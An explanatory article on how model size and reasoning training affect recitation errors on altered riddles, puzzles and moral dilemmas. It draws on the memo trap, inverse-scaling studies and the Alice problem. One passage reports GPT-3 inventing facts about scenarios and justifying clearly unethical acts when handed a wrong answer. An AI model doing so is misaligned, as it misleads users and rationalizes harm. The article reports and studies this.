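# How model size and reasoning training change errors on altered dilemmas and puzzles

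## What altered problems test and how the errors are counted

An altered problem is a near copy of a famous riddle, puzzle or moral dilemma, with a small change that makes the usual answer wrong or removes the difficulty. Researchers and hobbyists use altered problems to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the models often answer as if nothing had changed. A reply that gives the original problem's known answer to an altered problem is called a recitation error. Because the original's answer is all over the internet, a model that gets it right shows little about its reasoning. A correct answer to the altered version is better evidence, though how much better depends on how researchers build the test and mark the replies.

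### Language models, scale and memorized text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and some models have more than a trillion. Training uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it.

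This procedure leads the model to memorize text that is repeated often. A sentence that occurs once in the training text changes the parameters slightly, and training on other sentences mostly undoes that change. When thousands of web pages repeat a riddle word for word with the same answer below it, training shifts the parameters in the same direction thousands of times, and the model ends up giving a very high probability to that exact continuation.

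In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested how closely nine models could reproduce 30 riddles from the internet. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked for the rest, word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, and at 60% the remainder was largely a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" A completion counted as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of shared word sequence, where an exact copy scores 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced near-verbatim completions for 43% of the riddles, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B for only 3%. All nine models reproduced the riddle about an echo that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears". Some of the other riddles were not reproduced by any model.

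The same researchers then found that when recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, the odds of answering it correctly were 43% higher, while the odds of answering its altered version correctly were 24% lower. This is a correlation, but it is hard to explain by general ability, which should help on both versions. A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve its altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it answered the altered riddles correctly in 86.0% of attempts, compared with 34.6% for Claude.

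### Two worked examples

The surgeon riddle is probably the best-known case. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), which compares language models with human riddle-solvers, gives a common version of the original. A father and son are in a traffic accident that kills the father. At the hospital, the surgeon sees the son and cries out that the boy is the surgeon's own son. How can that be? The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man.

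Ludditus' blog post *claudes dirty secrets* (2025) reproduces an altered version by Riley Goodside, an engineer known for his experiments with prompts. In it, an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son, and the question is again how this is possible. The correct answer is that the surgeon is the boy's father, as the question states, so there is nothing to explain. The recitation error is to answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which contradicts both the surgeon's stated sex and relation to the boy. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tried a similar version on several commercial models, and some still answered "mother".

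The trolley problem comes from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for running psychological tests on language models, reprints Thomson's version, in which a trolley's brakes have failed and five workmen are on the track ahead. The driver can turn onto a side track, where one workman cannot get away in time. Many retellings replace the driver with a bystander at a lever. The difficulty in both versions is that turning the trolley results in one death instead of five but kills someone who would otherwise have lived.

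*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered prompts, includes a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading towards five people who are already dead, and one living person is tied to the other track. The correct answer is to leave the lever alone, since pulling it would kill one person and save nobody. The recitation error is to pull it to save five lives. A milder form of the error is to set out the usual debate between saving more lives and refusing to kill, as though the five were still alive.

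Dilemmas are harder to mark than riddles. A grader can mark an answer to the surgeon riddle by checking whether it says "mother". In the trolley problem, "don't pull" is the correct answer to the altered version but also a defensible answer to the original. A grader who looked only for yes or no would give full marks to a model that missed the word "dead" and refused on principle to kill anyone. To catch this error, the grader has to read the model's reasons.

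### The paired gap and what it leaves open

Most of the careful studies use a paired design, in which researchers match every original problem with an altered version and give both to the same model in separate conversations. The paired gap is the model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered versions, in percentage points.

Accuracy on altered problems alone cannot distinguish recitation from a general inability to solve puzzles. The table illustrates this with three hypothetical models that each answer 50 pairs. The last column gives their scores on another version of each problem, which has the same logic as the altered one but a different story.

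| Invented model | Original | Altered | Paired gap | Same logic, different story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 90% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 60% |

All three models get 30 of the 50 altered problems right. The paired gap distinguishes model B, which does no better on the famous versions and so is probably just weak at puzzles. Models A and C have the same gap, but for different reasons. Model A can do the reasoning when the story is unfamiliar, so its failures on the altered problems must come largely from their resemblance to famous text. Model C cannot do the reasoning whether or not the story is familiar. It scores 90% on the originals because it has memorized their answers, which don't help on the altered problems.

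Writing a same-logic version mostly means changing the setting and characters. A version of Goodside's riddle might have a driving examiner, the uncle of the girl in the car, say that he cannot test her because she is his niece. An original problem can be retold in the same way, and *R.U.Psycho?* includes the trolley problem as an airplane crash. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, prepared same-logic versions of 64 of their altered puzzles.

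A model with a gap of zero may still be making a fair number of recitation errors, because altered problems are usually much easier than their originals. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults and excluded any answer where the participant already knew the riddle. The participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, a paired gap of minus 30 points. A solver with no memorized answer to recite should therefore have a gap below zero on a test like this one.

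The gap can also shrink without any improvement on the altered problems. This happens when a model starts to treat genuine classics as trick questions (overcorrection) and its accuracy on the originals falls. Readers therefore need both accuracies to interpret the gap.

### Three kinds of change

Many alterations remove the difficulty. Malek and colleagues start from a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same color. They cannot, and the proof takes some thought. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two. Lowering a count by one changes its remainder after division by three in the same way as raising it by two, so remainders that start out different stay different. The three remainders start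 as 1, 0 and 2, but a single color would require two counts of zero, which have equal remainders. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after fifteen meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

Other alterations change the answer but leave the problem about as hard. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three. The inverse version in *Misguided Attention* has two cars and one donkey, and the host reveals a car. The first pick is now a car two times in three, so the contestant should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models gave a strategy for winning the donkey instead of the car.

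The last kind of change leaves no solution. In a common form of the bridge-and-torch puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge must all get over in 17 minutes, at most two at a time, carrying one torch between them. The trick is to send the two slowest together. One of cpldcpu's versions slows the second walker from 2 minutes to 3. The best schedule then takes 20 minutes, and the correct response is that the task is impossible. (Another version lets the bridge hold all four at once, which removes the difficulty: they walk over together in 10 minutes.)

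Some of these changes give better evidence of recitation than others. When a change removes the difficulty, the problem takes almost no skill to solve, so a wrong answer that matches the famous one is hard to explain except as recitation. The inverse Monty Hall problem is a weaker test, because many people who have never heard of the original would get it wrong, and with only two options a guess will match the famous answer half the time. Errors on an impossible problem may also come from a habit of supplying some solution to whatever is asked, as when a model invents a new and faulty 17-minute schedule instead of reciting the known one.

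### Ambiguous items and accepted answers

Some altered problems have more than one defensible answer. cpldcpu acknowledges this for a reworked version of the unexpected-hanging paradox, in which a prisoner reasons that his execution cannot come as a surprise, but not for others. In the inverse Monty Hall problem, cpldcpu does not state that the host knows what is behind the doors. If he opened one at random and revealed a car, staying and swapping would be equally good. An item labeled "easy" is set on an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A calls B a knave, and B calls A a liar. Either could be the knight, so the question of who is who has two consistent answers.

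Fascendini and colleagues ran into this problem with their own riddles. They had committed in advance to strict scoring, with one intended answer per riddle. When they read the replies, they found that other answers sometimes worked too, so they made a more permissive key their main measure and reported both. In one of the original riddles, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth. He saves himself by saying that he will be hanged, because hanging him would make the statement true and beheading him would make it false. In the altered version the truth sets him free, so he need only say something true. But the original answer still works, because it creates the same kind of paradox. A model that recites it is therefore marked right under the permissive key and wrong under the strict one.

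The choice of answer key can change scores considerably. On the original riddles, human participants scored 36.7% under strict scoring and 50.5% under permissive scoring, for the same written answers. On the altered riddles, scores rose less, from 77.4% to 80.5%. The overall pattern held under both keys, but a difference of a few points between two studies may reflect only their answer keys.

It also matters who marks the answers. Malek and colleagues had four people mark the main set by hand. One person marked each answer, and all four settled any that someone had flagged as ambiguous. Fascendini and colleagues used another language model to judge 5,400 replies and had a person check 240 of them. Agreement between the model and the person on accuracy was .90 to .93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

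### Why scale and reasoning training could cut either way

Studies of altered problems since 2022 bear on whether larger models make fewer recitation errors and whether reasoning training reduces them. A larger model can store more of its training text, which should make recitation more common, but it is usually also better at following the details of a question. Reasoning training rewards a model for correct final answers after it writes out long working. The model can use that working to account for the changed detail, but it can also use it to build an elaborate argument for the answer it has memorized.

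The cleanest comparison would vary either model size or reasoning training and hold everything else fixed. This is seldom possible with commercial models, because their developers mostly do not publish parameter counts, and a new reasoning model tends to differ from its predecessor in data and size as well as training.

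## Larger models repeated famous phrases more often, 2022 to 2023

Developers often train a family of models that differ in size but share a design and most of their training text. Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size much better than comparing chatbots from different companies. By 2022, researchers had used such families to show that larger models did better on a wide range of tasks. But when a prompt asked for an unusual ending to a proverb, larger models were more likely to favor the usual one.

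### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling occurs when performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. Researchers later extended the term to cover accuracy that falls as a model reasons for longer. To collect examples, researchers at New York University, the nonprofit FAR AI and elsewhere ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, from June 27 to October 27, 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's rules and results.

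Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers and a graph of how several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 performed on them. The organizers then ran the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not use, in case someone had picked questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. Crowd workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task to check the submitted answers, because a dataset with its right and wrong answers switched would show inverse scaling on almost any subject.

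The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The $250,000 prize pool included a $100,000 grand prize, but the organizers awarded only third prizes, giving $5,000 to each of eleven tasks. They thought many entries showed real inverse scaling without showing that the failure would matter much in practice.

In four of the eleven tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in training. One of these tasks redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Another asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often. That trend was stronger in two model families that had extra training on human ratings, which is meant to make models better at following instructions.

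### The memo trap

The task closest to an altered problem is the memo trap, which Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu of the University of Washington submitted. It has 936 questions, and its standard example is:

> Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow

The two possible answers, or classes, are "heavy.", which is correct, and "fonder." The crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every question they checked.

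A memo trap is simpler than an altered riddle. The prompt gives the new ending word outright, so the model has no hidden change to notice and nothing to work out. If it still chooses "fonder", poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

The organizers took the probability that the model gave to each of the two endings as a continuation of the prompt, divided each by the sum of the two, and counted the model as correct if "heavy." had the larger share. If a model gives "fonder." a probability of 0.60 and "heavy." a probability of 0.03, the share for "heavy." is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 5%, and the model gets the question wrong. A much weaker model might give "fonder." 0.001 and "heavy." 0.002. It gets the question right because "heavy." has two-thirds of the total, even though the model would almost certainly produce some other word if it had to write the ending itself.

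Random guessing scores 50% on this test, and a model that neither understood the instruction nor had memorized the proverbs should score about the same. Accuracy well below 50% therefore suggests recitation, even though the test has no original problems from which to calculate a paired gap.

The organizers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a family of unreleased Anthropic models. They also tested versions of GPT-3 and the Anthropic models that were trained further to be more helpful. The models ranged from a few million to 280 billion parameters. Results for Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, and for GPT-4 came after the contest.

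In most families, accuracy fell with every increase in size. OPT's accuracy fluctuated slightly and rose a little among its largest models, and PaLM's rose slightly at the largest size, but both families started above 50% and ended below it. The families' training text differed, so the trend probably did not come from an oddity in one company's data.

GPT-4 also scored below 50% on the memo trap, both in its basic version and in an early version trained further on human feedback. The basic version did worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had sent the organizers the model's results on five of the winning tasks. GPT-4 did well on three of them, including a test of logical deduction, so its failure on the memo trap did not reflect a general weakness. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, and McKenzie and colleagues knew nothing else about the two versions. The results therefore cannot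 be used to extend the curve for GPT-3, and show only that a much more capable model could still fail the test.

McKenzie and colleagues raise one objection to the task. A model might give "fonder" a high probability because the word can begin a longer ending that follows the instruction, such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder, but the suitcase heavy." The model would still be marked wrong. They suggest adding a period to both answers. The example they print already has one, so the objection has little force there, because a model producing the longer ending would put a comma after "fonder". The objection could matter more for any questions without the period.

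The organizers gave every model the same plain text, including the Anthropic models whose extra training had used dialogue. They acknowledge that this may have affected those models' results. It can't explain the decline in the basic models, which had only been trained to continue text.

### How memorization grows with size

Larger models do memorize more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this with GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so they could take passages from it, give a model the beginning of each one and check whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and 50 of them came to about 25 words.)

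They found three relationships, all of them log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in one quantity adds about the same number of percentage points to another:

- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The fit was almost perfect.
- **Duplication.** The more often a passage occurred in the training text, the more likely the models were to reproduce it. The passages in this test occurred between 2 and about 900 times.
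- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after seeing 50 tokens of lead-in and 65% after seeing 450.

A larger model might also complete more passages because it is better at predicting text. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, whose training text was different. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its success must have come from memory. The researchers deliberately included many duplicated passages in the sample, so the 40% does not apply to training text in general.

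A proverb is an extreme case of duplication. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" must appear on the web far more than 900 times, and a model has to remember only one word to fall into the memo trap, instead of 25. This may be why quite small models already did badly. The result for prompt length is relevant to altered riddles, which can repeat dozens of words from the original before or after the change.

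### Why better instruction following may not be enough

The memo trap's creators think larger models do worse on it because they memorize common texts more deeply. In their view, this overrides larger models' usual advantage in following instructions, which should help on the task. The organizers published this explanation in *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*.

Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. The instruction raises the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "heavy." and "fonder." by some amount *i*, and the memorized proverb lowers it by *m*. If nothing else affects the ratio, "heavy." gets 1 / (1 + e^(*m* − *i*)) of the two words' combined probability, which is above 50% whenever *i* is greater than *m*. The values below are made up.

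| Invented model | Instruction (*i*) | Memory (*m*) | Share for "heavy." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Large | 3.0 | 3.5 | 38% |
| Very large | 6.0 | 4.0 | 88% |

Instruction following improves at every step in the table, but the medium model does worse than the small one because memory grows by more. Accuracy recovers only when instruction following starts to grow by more than memory, and it passes 50% only when instruction following is the stronger of the two. The measurements by Carlini and colleagues show that memorization grows with size, but not whether or when instruction following will catch up.

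### Whether still larger models recovered

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) tested whether the trend would reverse in larger models. They ran the eleven winning tasks on four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which had used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. One improved steadily with size, and six were U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell and then rose again as the models grew.

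Wei and colleagues count the memo trap among the six, but accuracy on it recovered only a little. It fell from 54.6% in the smallest PaLM model to 31.0% in the third, then rose to 40.2% in the largest, which was still below chance and well below the smallest model. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about this task and two others.

Different prompts helped much more. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on the memo trap with four kinds of prompt.

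| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| One solved example, chosen at random | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| One solved example, always the same | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| The same example with its reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

The last row is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the example includes step-by-step reasoning and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. It raised the largest model's accuracy by almost 17 points over the same example without reasoning. PaLM had no reasoning training, so the improvement came from the prompt alone. The smallest model's accuracy fell sharply, which Wei and colleagues attribute to small models' limited ability to reason step by step. Chain-of-thought prompts were also scored differently. The model's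 written answer had to match the correct one exactly, so guessing would no longer score 50%.

These results suggest that the larger PaLM models could do the task but often failed when given only the instruction. Even one solved example shows that the familiar ending is wrong, so the bottom rows are limited evidence about ordinary use, where people rarely include a solved example. In the contest's own tests, solved examples also helped Anthropic's models at each size, but accuracy still declined among the larger ones.

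Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shape appears when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. In the memo trap, the distractor is repeating the famous quote and the real task is changing its ending. Small models can do neither, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they score below chance. Large models can ignore the distractor. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

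McKenzie and colleagues were less confident about tasks that set the prompt against memorized text. They thought larger models might learn when to give the prompt priority, but might also favor memorized text even more as training continued. A commenter on the organizers' announcement concluded from an earlier version of the PaLM paper that scale had resolved inverse scaling, which was now mainly "a cautionary lesson in extrapolation". That conclusion was premature for the memo trap, on which PaLM scored 40.2% and GPT-4 scored below chance.

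### The decline during training

Scale also includes the amount of training text. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) separated this from model size by using Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had trained all eight on the Pile and saved copies of each during training. Michaelov and Bergen tested copies from eight points in training, between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens, on ten of the contest's tasks and two versions of a test about common misconceptions.

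On the memo trap, larger models were less accurate, and so were models trained on more text. Accuracy also fell more during training in larger models. All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Four of the other eleven tests showed the same pattern.

This is some of the best evidence that memorization causes the decline, because it compares earlier and later copies of the same model. As training continues, the model is trained on the same proverbs repeatedly, and Carlini and colleagues found that duplication is one of three things that increase memorization. McKenzie and colleagues had also tracked the Anthropic models through training. The small models improved on the memo trap as they were trained on more text, while the large ones improved at first and then got worse.

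The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. In PaLM, the upturn came somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so Pythia could not have shown an upturn at that scale. Michaelov and Bergen also had only one training run for each size, so a quirk of a single run could affect the results.

### Moral judgments in GPT-3

A separate 2022 study of moral judgment, which none of the eleven winning tasks covered, also reported signs of inverse scaling. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman of Generally Intelligent (now Imbue), tested GPT-3 on ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". Given solved examples similar to each scenario, GPT-3 got 94.5% right, slightly more than the 93.7% of the crowd workers hired for the study.

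They then reworded scenarios to make GPT-3 fail. In one original scenario, the speaker ignores his friends when they insist that he is too drunk to drive home. In the reworded version, their warning leads him to drive home "extremely slowly and carefully". GPT-3 switched from the correct answer to "not wrong". This test is the reverse of an altered problem because it changes the wording but keeps the right answer. Both kinds of test can detect a model that relies on wording rather than meaning.

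Ten people rated each version, and for most scenarios they still agreed with the original label. In one exception, Albrecht and colleagues changed adopting a cat from a shelter to "I wanted the cat, so I took it", and only 20% of the raters thought the new version was not wrong. The new wording reads like theft, so the answer counted as GPT-3's error was the one most raters gave.

Albrecht and colleagues plotted the misclassified scenarios across four sizes of GPT-3 to see whether scale would solve the problem. On some of them, the model became more certain of the wrong answer as it got larger. This is weaker evidence than the memo trap, because a large model's errors will include some questions that a smaller one got right, even if the larger one is better overall. GPT-3's overall accuracy rose from 57.0% in the smallest model to 85.8% in the largest of the same generation. The study reports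 the effect only in "certain examples", while a company blog post, Imbue's *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, reports it "in many cases", and neither gives a number.

Asking GPT-3 to reason before it answered did not help in preliminary experiments by Albrecht and colleagues. The model often made up facts about the scenario, and these seemed to bias its answer. When the researchers supplied the wrong answer and asked for reasons, GPT-3 justified clearly unethical acts. Chain-of-thought prompting had worked for PaLM on the memo trap, but that task requires little reasoning beyond following the instruction, while a moral scenario leaves far more room to argue for the wrong answer.

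In an update to the blog post, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right. It still failed on one in which the speaker moves a pen to a spot an inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose, which is where the eye is. The team could not tell whether the improvement came from better reasoning, further training or something else. GPT-4 had scored below chance on the memo trap, so improvement on one test of misleading wording did not guarantee improvement on another.

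### Proverb tests since 2023

The models in these studies are now several generations old. There appear to be no published memo trap scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, although a result in a longer paper would be easy to miss. The below-chance results from 2022 and 2023 therefore don't establish whether those newer models still repeat the famous phrases.

Researchers still use the memo trap, mainly to test ways of making small models rely more on the prompt. *IRCAN* (2024) strengthens the parts of a network that respond most to the prompt. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity to shift it toward either the prompt or its memory. The paper uses the memo trap as one of five basic tests, and its four main models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

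The closest available test of newer models uses Italian proverbs. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 proverbs and told them to complete each one exactly by choosing from five options. Four options were invented endings, so the correct answer was always the fifth, "none of the other answers". OpenAI's o3 scored 86% on this version and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 6%. When the researchers added the real ending to the list, nine of the models scored above 90%.

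Size did not predict these scores well. Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters compared with Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion, scored 28%. Reasoning made a clearer difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74%, compared with 40% for DeepSeek V3, which is the same size but not a reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73% with its thinking mode on and 46% with it off.

The errors differed in kind from those on the memo trap, however. Most models usually went wrong by choosing a paraphrase of the real ending, as if "Actions speak louder than words" ended with "at higher volume compared to speech". That ignores the instruction to complete the proverb exactly, but it does not repeat the memorized ending, which was not among the options.

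## The first reasoning models on altered puzzles, 2024 to early 2025

By the spring of 2024, chatbots followed instructions far better than GPT-3 had, but when a famous puzzle was altered, they still gave the answer to the original. Three sets of simple problems that the best chatbots got wrong appeared that May. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The problem sets therefore offer a before-and-after test of reasoning training, though a rough one, because all three had been on the public web for months before the new models came out.

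### Chat models on *Misguided Attention*

cpldcpu began the *Misguided Attention* collection on May 20, 2024, and other users soon contributed prompts. The introduction compares the models' mistakes to the Einstellung effect in human psychology. People who recognize a familiar kind of problem tend to apply the routine they learned for it, even when it doesn't fit.

Version 0.2 of the collection, from November 2024, includes cpldcpu's notes on which chat models had solved some of the puzzles.

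| Altered problem | Models that solved it |
|---|---|
| Trolley heading for five people who are already dead | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo only |
| Monty Hall, but the host opens the contestant's own door | GPT-4o and Yi-Large; GPT-4 Turbo failed |
| Barber who shaves all the men who visit him | None consistently; two models did once |
| Schrödinger's cat, but the cat is dead from the start | None consistently without extra hints |
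| Measuring 4 liters with a 6-liter and a 12-liter jug | None |

These notes are informal and don't give the number of attempts. Still, GPT-4 Turbo solved the altered trolley problem but failed the altered Monty Hall problem, so success on one did not guarantee success on the other. The words "once" and "consistently" also show that a model's answer to the same prompt could be right on one attempt and wrong on another.

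The river-crossing puzzles are more informative, because the collection has several versions that resemble the original less and less. In the original, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. The first altered version keeps all of this but asks only how to get the goat across. The farmer can row it over in one trip, yet every model that cpldcpu tried gave the long solution to the original. Another version has only a man, a sheep and a boat that holds them both. Most models still gave messy answers with several trips, and some replies included precautions against the man eating the sheep.

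That last prompt shares almost no wording with the original riddle, so word-for-word memorization can't fully explain the error. The models seem to have also learned a looser association, in which a river, a boat and an animal are enough to trigger a plan with many crossings.

### Easy problems with disputed answers

In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) compiled questions on logic, space and language that people find easy but well-known models often failed. They found that better prompts could prevent some of the errors. The set is small, with 30 questions according to programmer Ciro Santilli's count.

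One of Williams and Huckle's questions is how best to find the fastest of six horses. It resembles a well-known interview puzzle in which only five of 25 horses can race at a time, so the solver has to plan a series of heats. Their version has no such limit, so all six horses can run in one race. A model that plans heats is probably applying the method for the interview puzzle.

Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many of the questions are subjective and says the one about the horses has two very good answers. He also criticizes a request for a sentence with no word found in the Bible, which many people would fail. That request has no famous original, so a model's total score on the set mixes recitation errors with other weaknesses.

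*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) presents PuzzleTrivial, a later dataset of altered puzzles that draws on Williams and Huckle's work. Where a change left several plausible answers, the puzzle includes an added instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution". This makes marking fairer, but it also hints that the puzzle is easier than it looks. A user who mistypes a riddle or describes an unusual case will not give that hint, so scores on these puzzles may overstate how well models handle everyday use.

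### The Alice in Wonderland problem

The third set tests whether a model can solve the same simple problem reliably when its details change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, wrote a template that begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters". The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They filled in the template in four ways:

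| Variation | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Anyone who can solve one of these can solve all four. But over 60 attempts at each, GPT-4's accuracy was close to 0% on variation 3 and close to 100% on variation 4. Chance cannot explain this gap, because if the model's true success rate were 50% on both, each score would have a standard error of only about 6 points. The gap remained whether the model was instructed to think carefully or to write only the answer.

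*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, the January 2026 version of the study by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, gives average accuracy over the four variations. GPT-4o scored 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. No other conventional model in the main comparison passed 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. These three were among the largest commercial models of the time, so scale probably helped raise average accuracy. It did not make the models reliable, since the swings were most visible in these same three.

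The researchers also checked whether the models lacked a basic skill the problem requires. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question to how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that had scored close to zero on the main problem did well on these, and the swings mostly disappeared. So the models could add and keep track of who was a girl, but they failed when they had to count the sisters from the brother's side.

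The Alice problem is not an altered problem, because it has no famous answer that the change makes wrong, but it shows how a test of altered problems can mislead. If a researcher had treated variation 4 as the original and variation 3 as the altered version, GPT-4 would have had a paired gap of nearly 100 points with no famous text to recite. Minor details can evidently have a large effect on a model's accuracy. The four variations differ in more than their numbers, since two of them mention the sisters first and only variation 3 has a single brother. A failure on one altered riddle is therefore weak evidence of recitation unless the model's wrong answer is the famous one, or the same pattern appears across many pairs.

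### Test problems that leak into training

A published test can end up in a model's training data. The Alice problem appeared in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, got nearly all of the variations right and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues then tried a version with a very similar structure that included both Alice and Bob, which they had not published before the model's release. The model's accuracy dropped sharply on this version.

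The researchers suspected that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data, and tested whether a leak could have this effect. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored close to zero on the Alice problem, and trained it further on examples generated from the template, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most of the variations and was also high on the Bob version, but it still did poorly on the version with both names.

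The experiment shows that a leak could produce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pattern of results, but not that one did. The model came out only about a month after the problem was published, which left little time for the problem to get into its training data. There was much more time for it to get into the training data of later models. The altered problems in *Misguided Attention* are on a public page, often with a hint about the right answer, and a model trained on that page could answer them correctly from memory, just as other models do with the originals.

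### How reasoning training works

OpenAI has published few details of how it made o1. In the model's system card, OpenAI states that it used reinforcement learning and that o1 can write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek was more open about its method, which it set out in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek V3 and used problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming. For each problem, the training goes through these steps:

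1. The model writes a group of separate answers to the problem. Each has some working followed by a final answer. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. It compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, and it runs the answer to a programming problem on test cases. The model also gets a reward for marking off its working from its final answer.
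3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The training process changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If the reward for layout is ignored, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has 0. In a group of eight answers with two correct, the average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer answers in its group are correct.

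The update rule also limits how far the model can move. Let *r* be the probability of an answer under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, and let *A* be its advantage. Training raises the average of this quantity over the group:

> min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*) × *A*) − *β* × *D*

Here clip(*r*) is *r* kept within a fixed range around 1. If the range were 0.8 to 1.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% in a single update would bring no further gain. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

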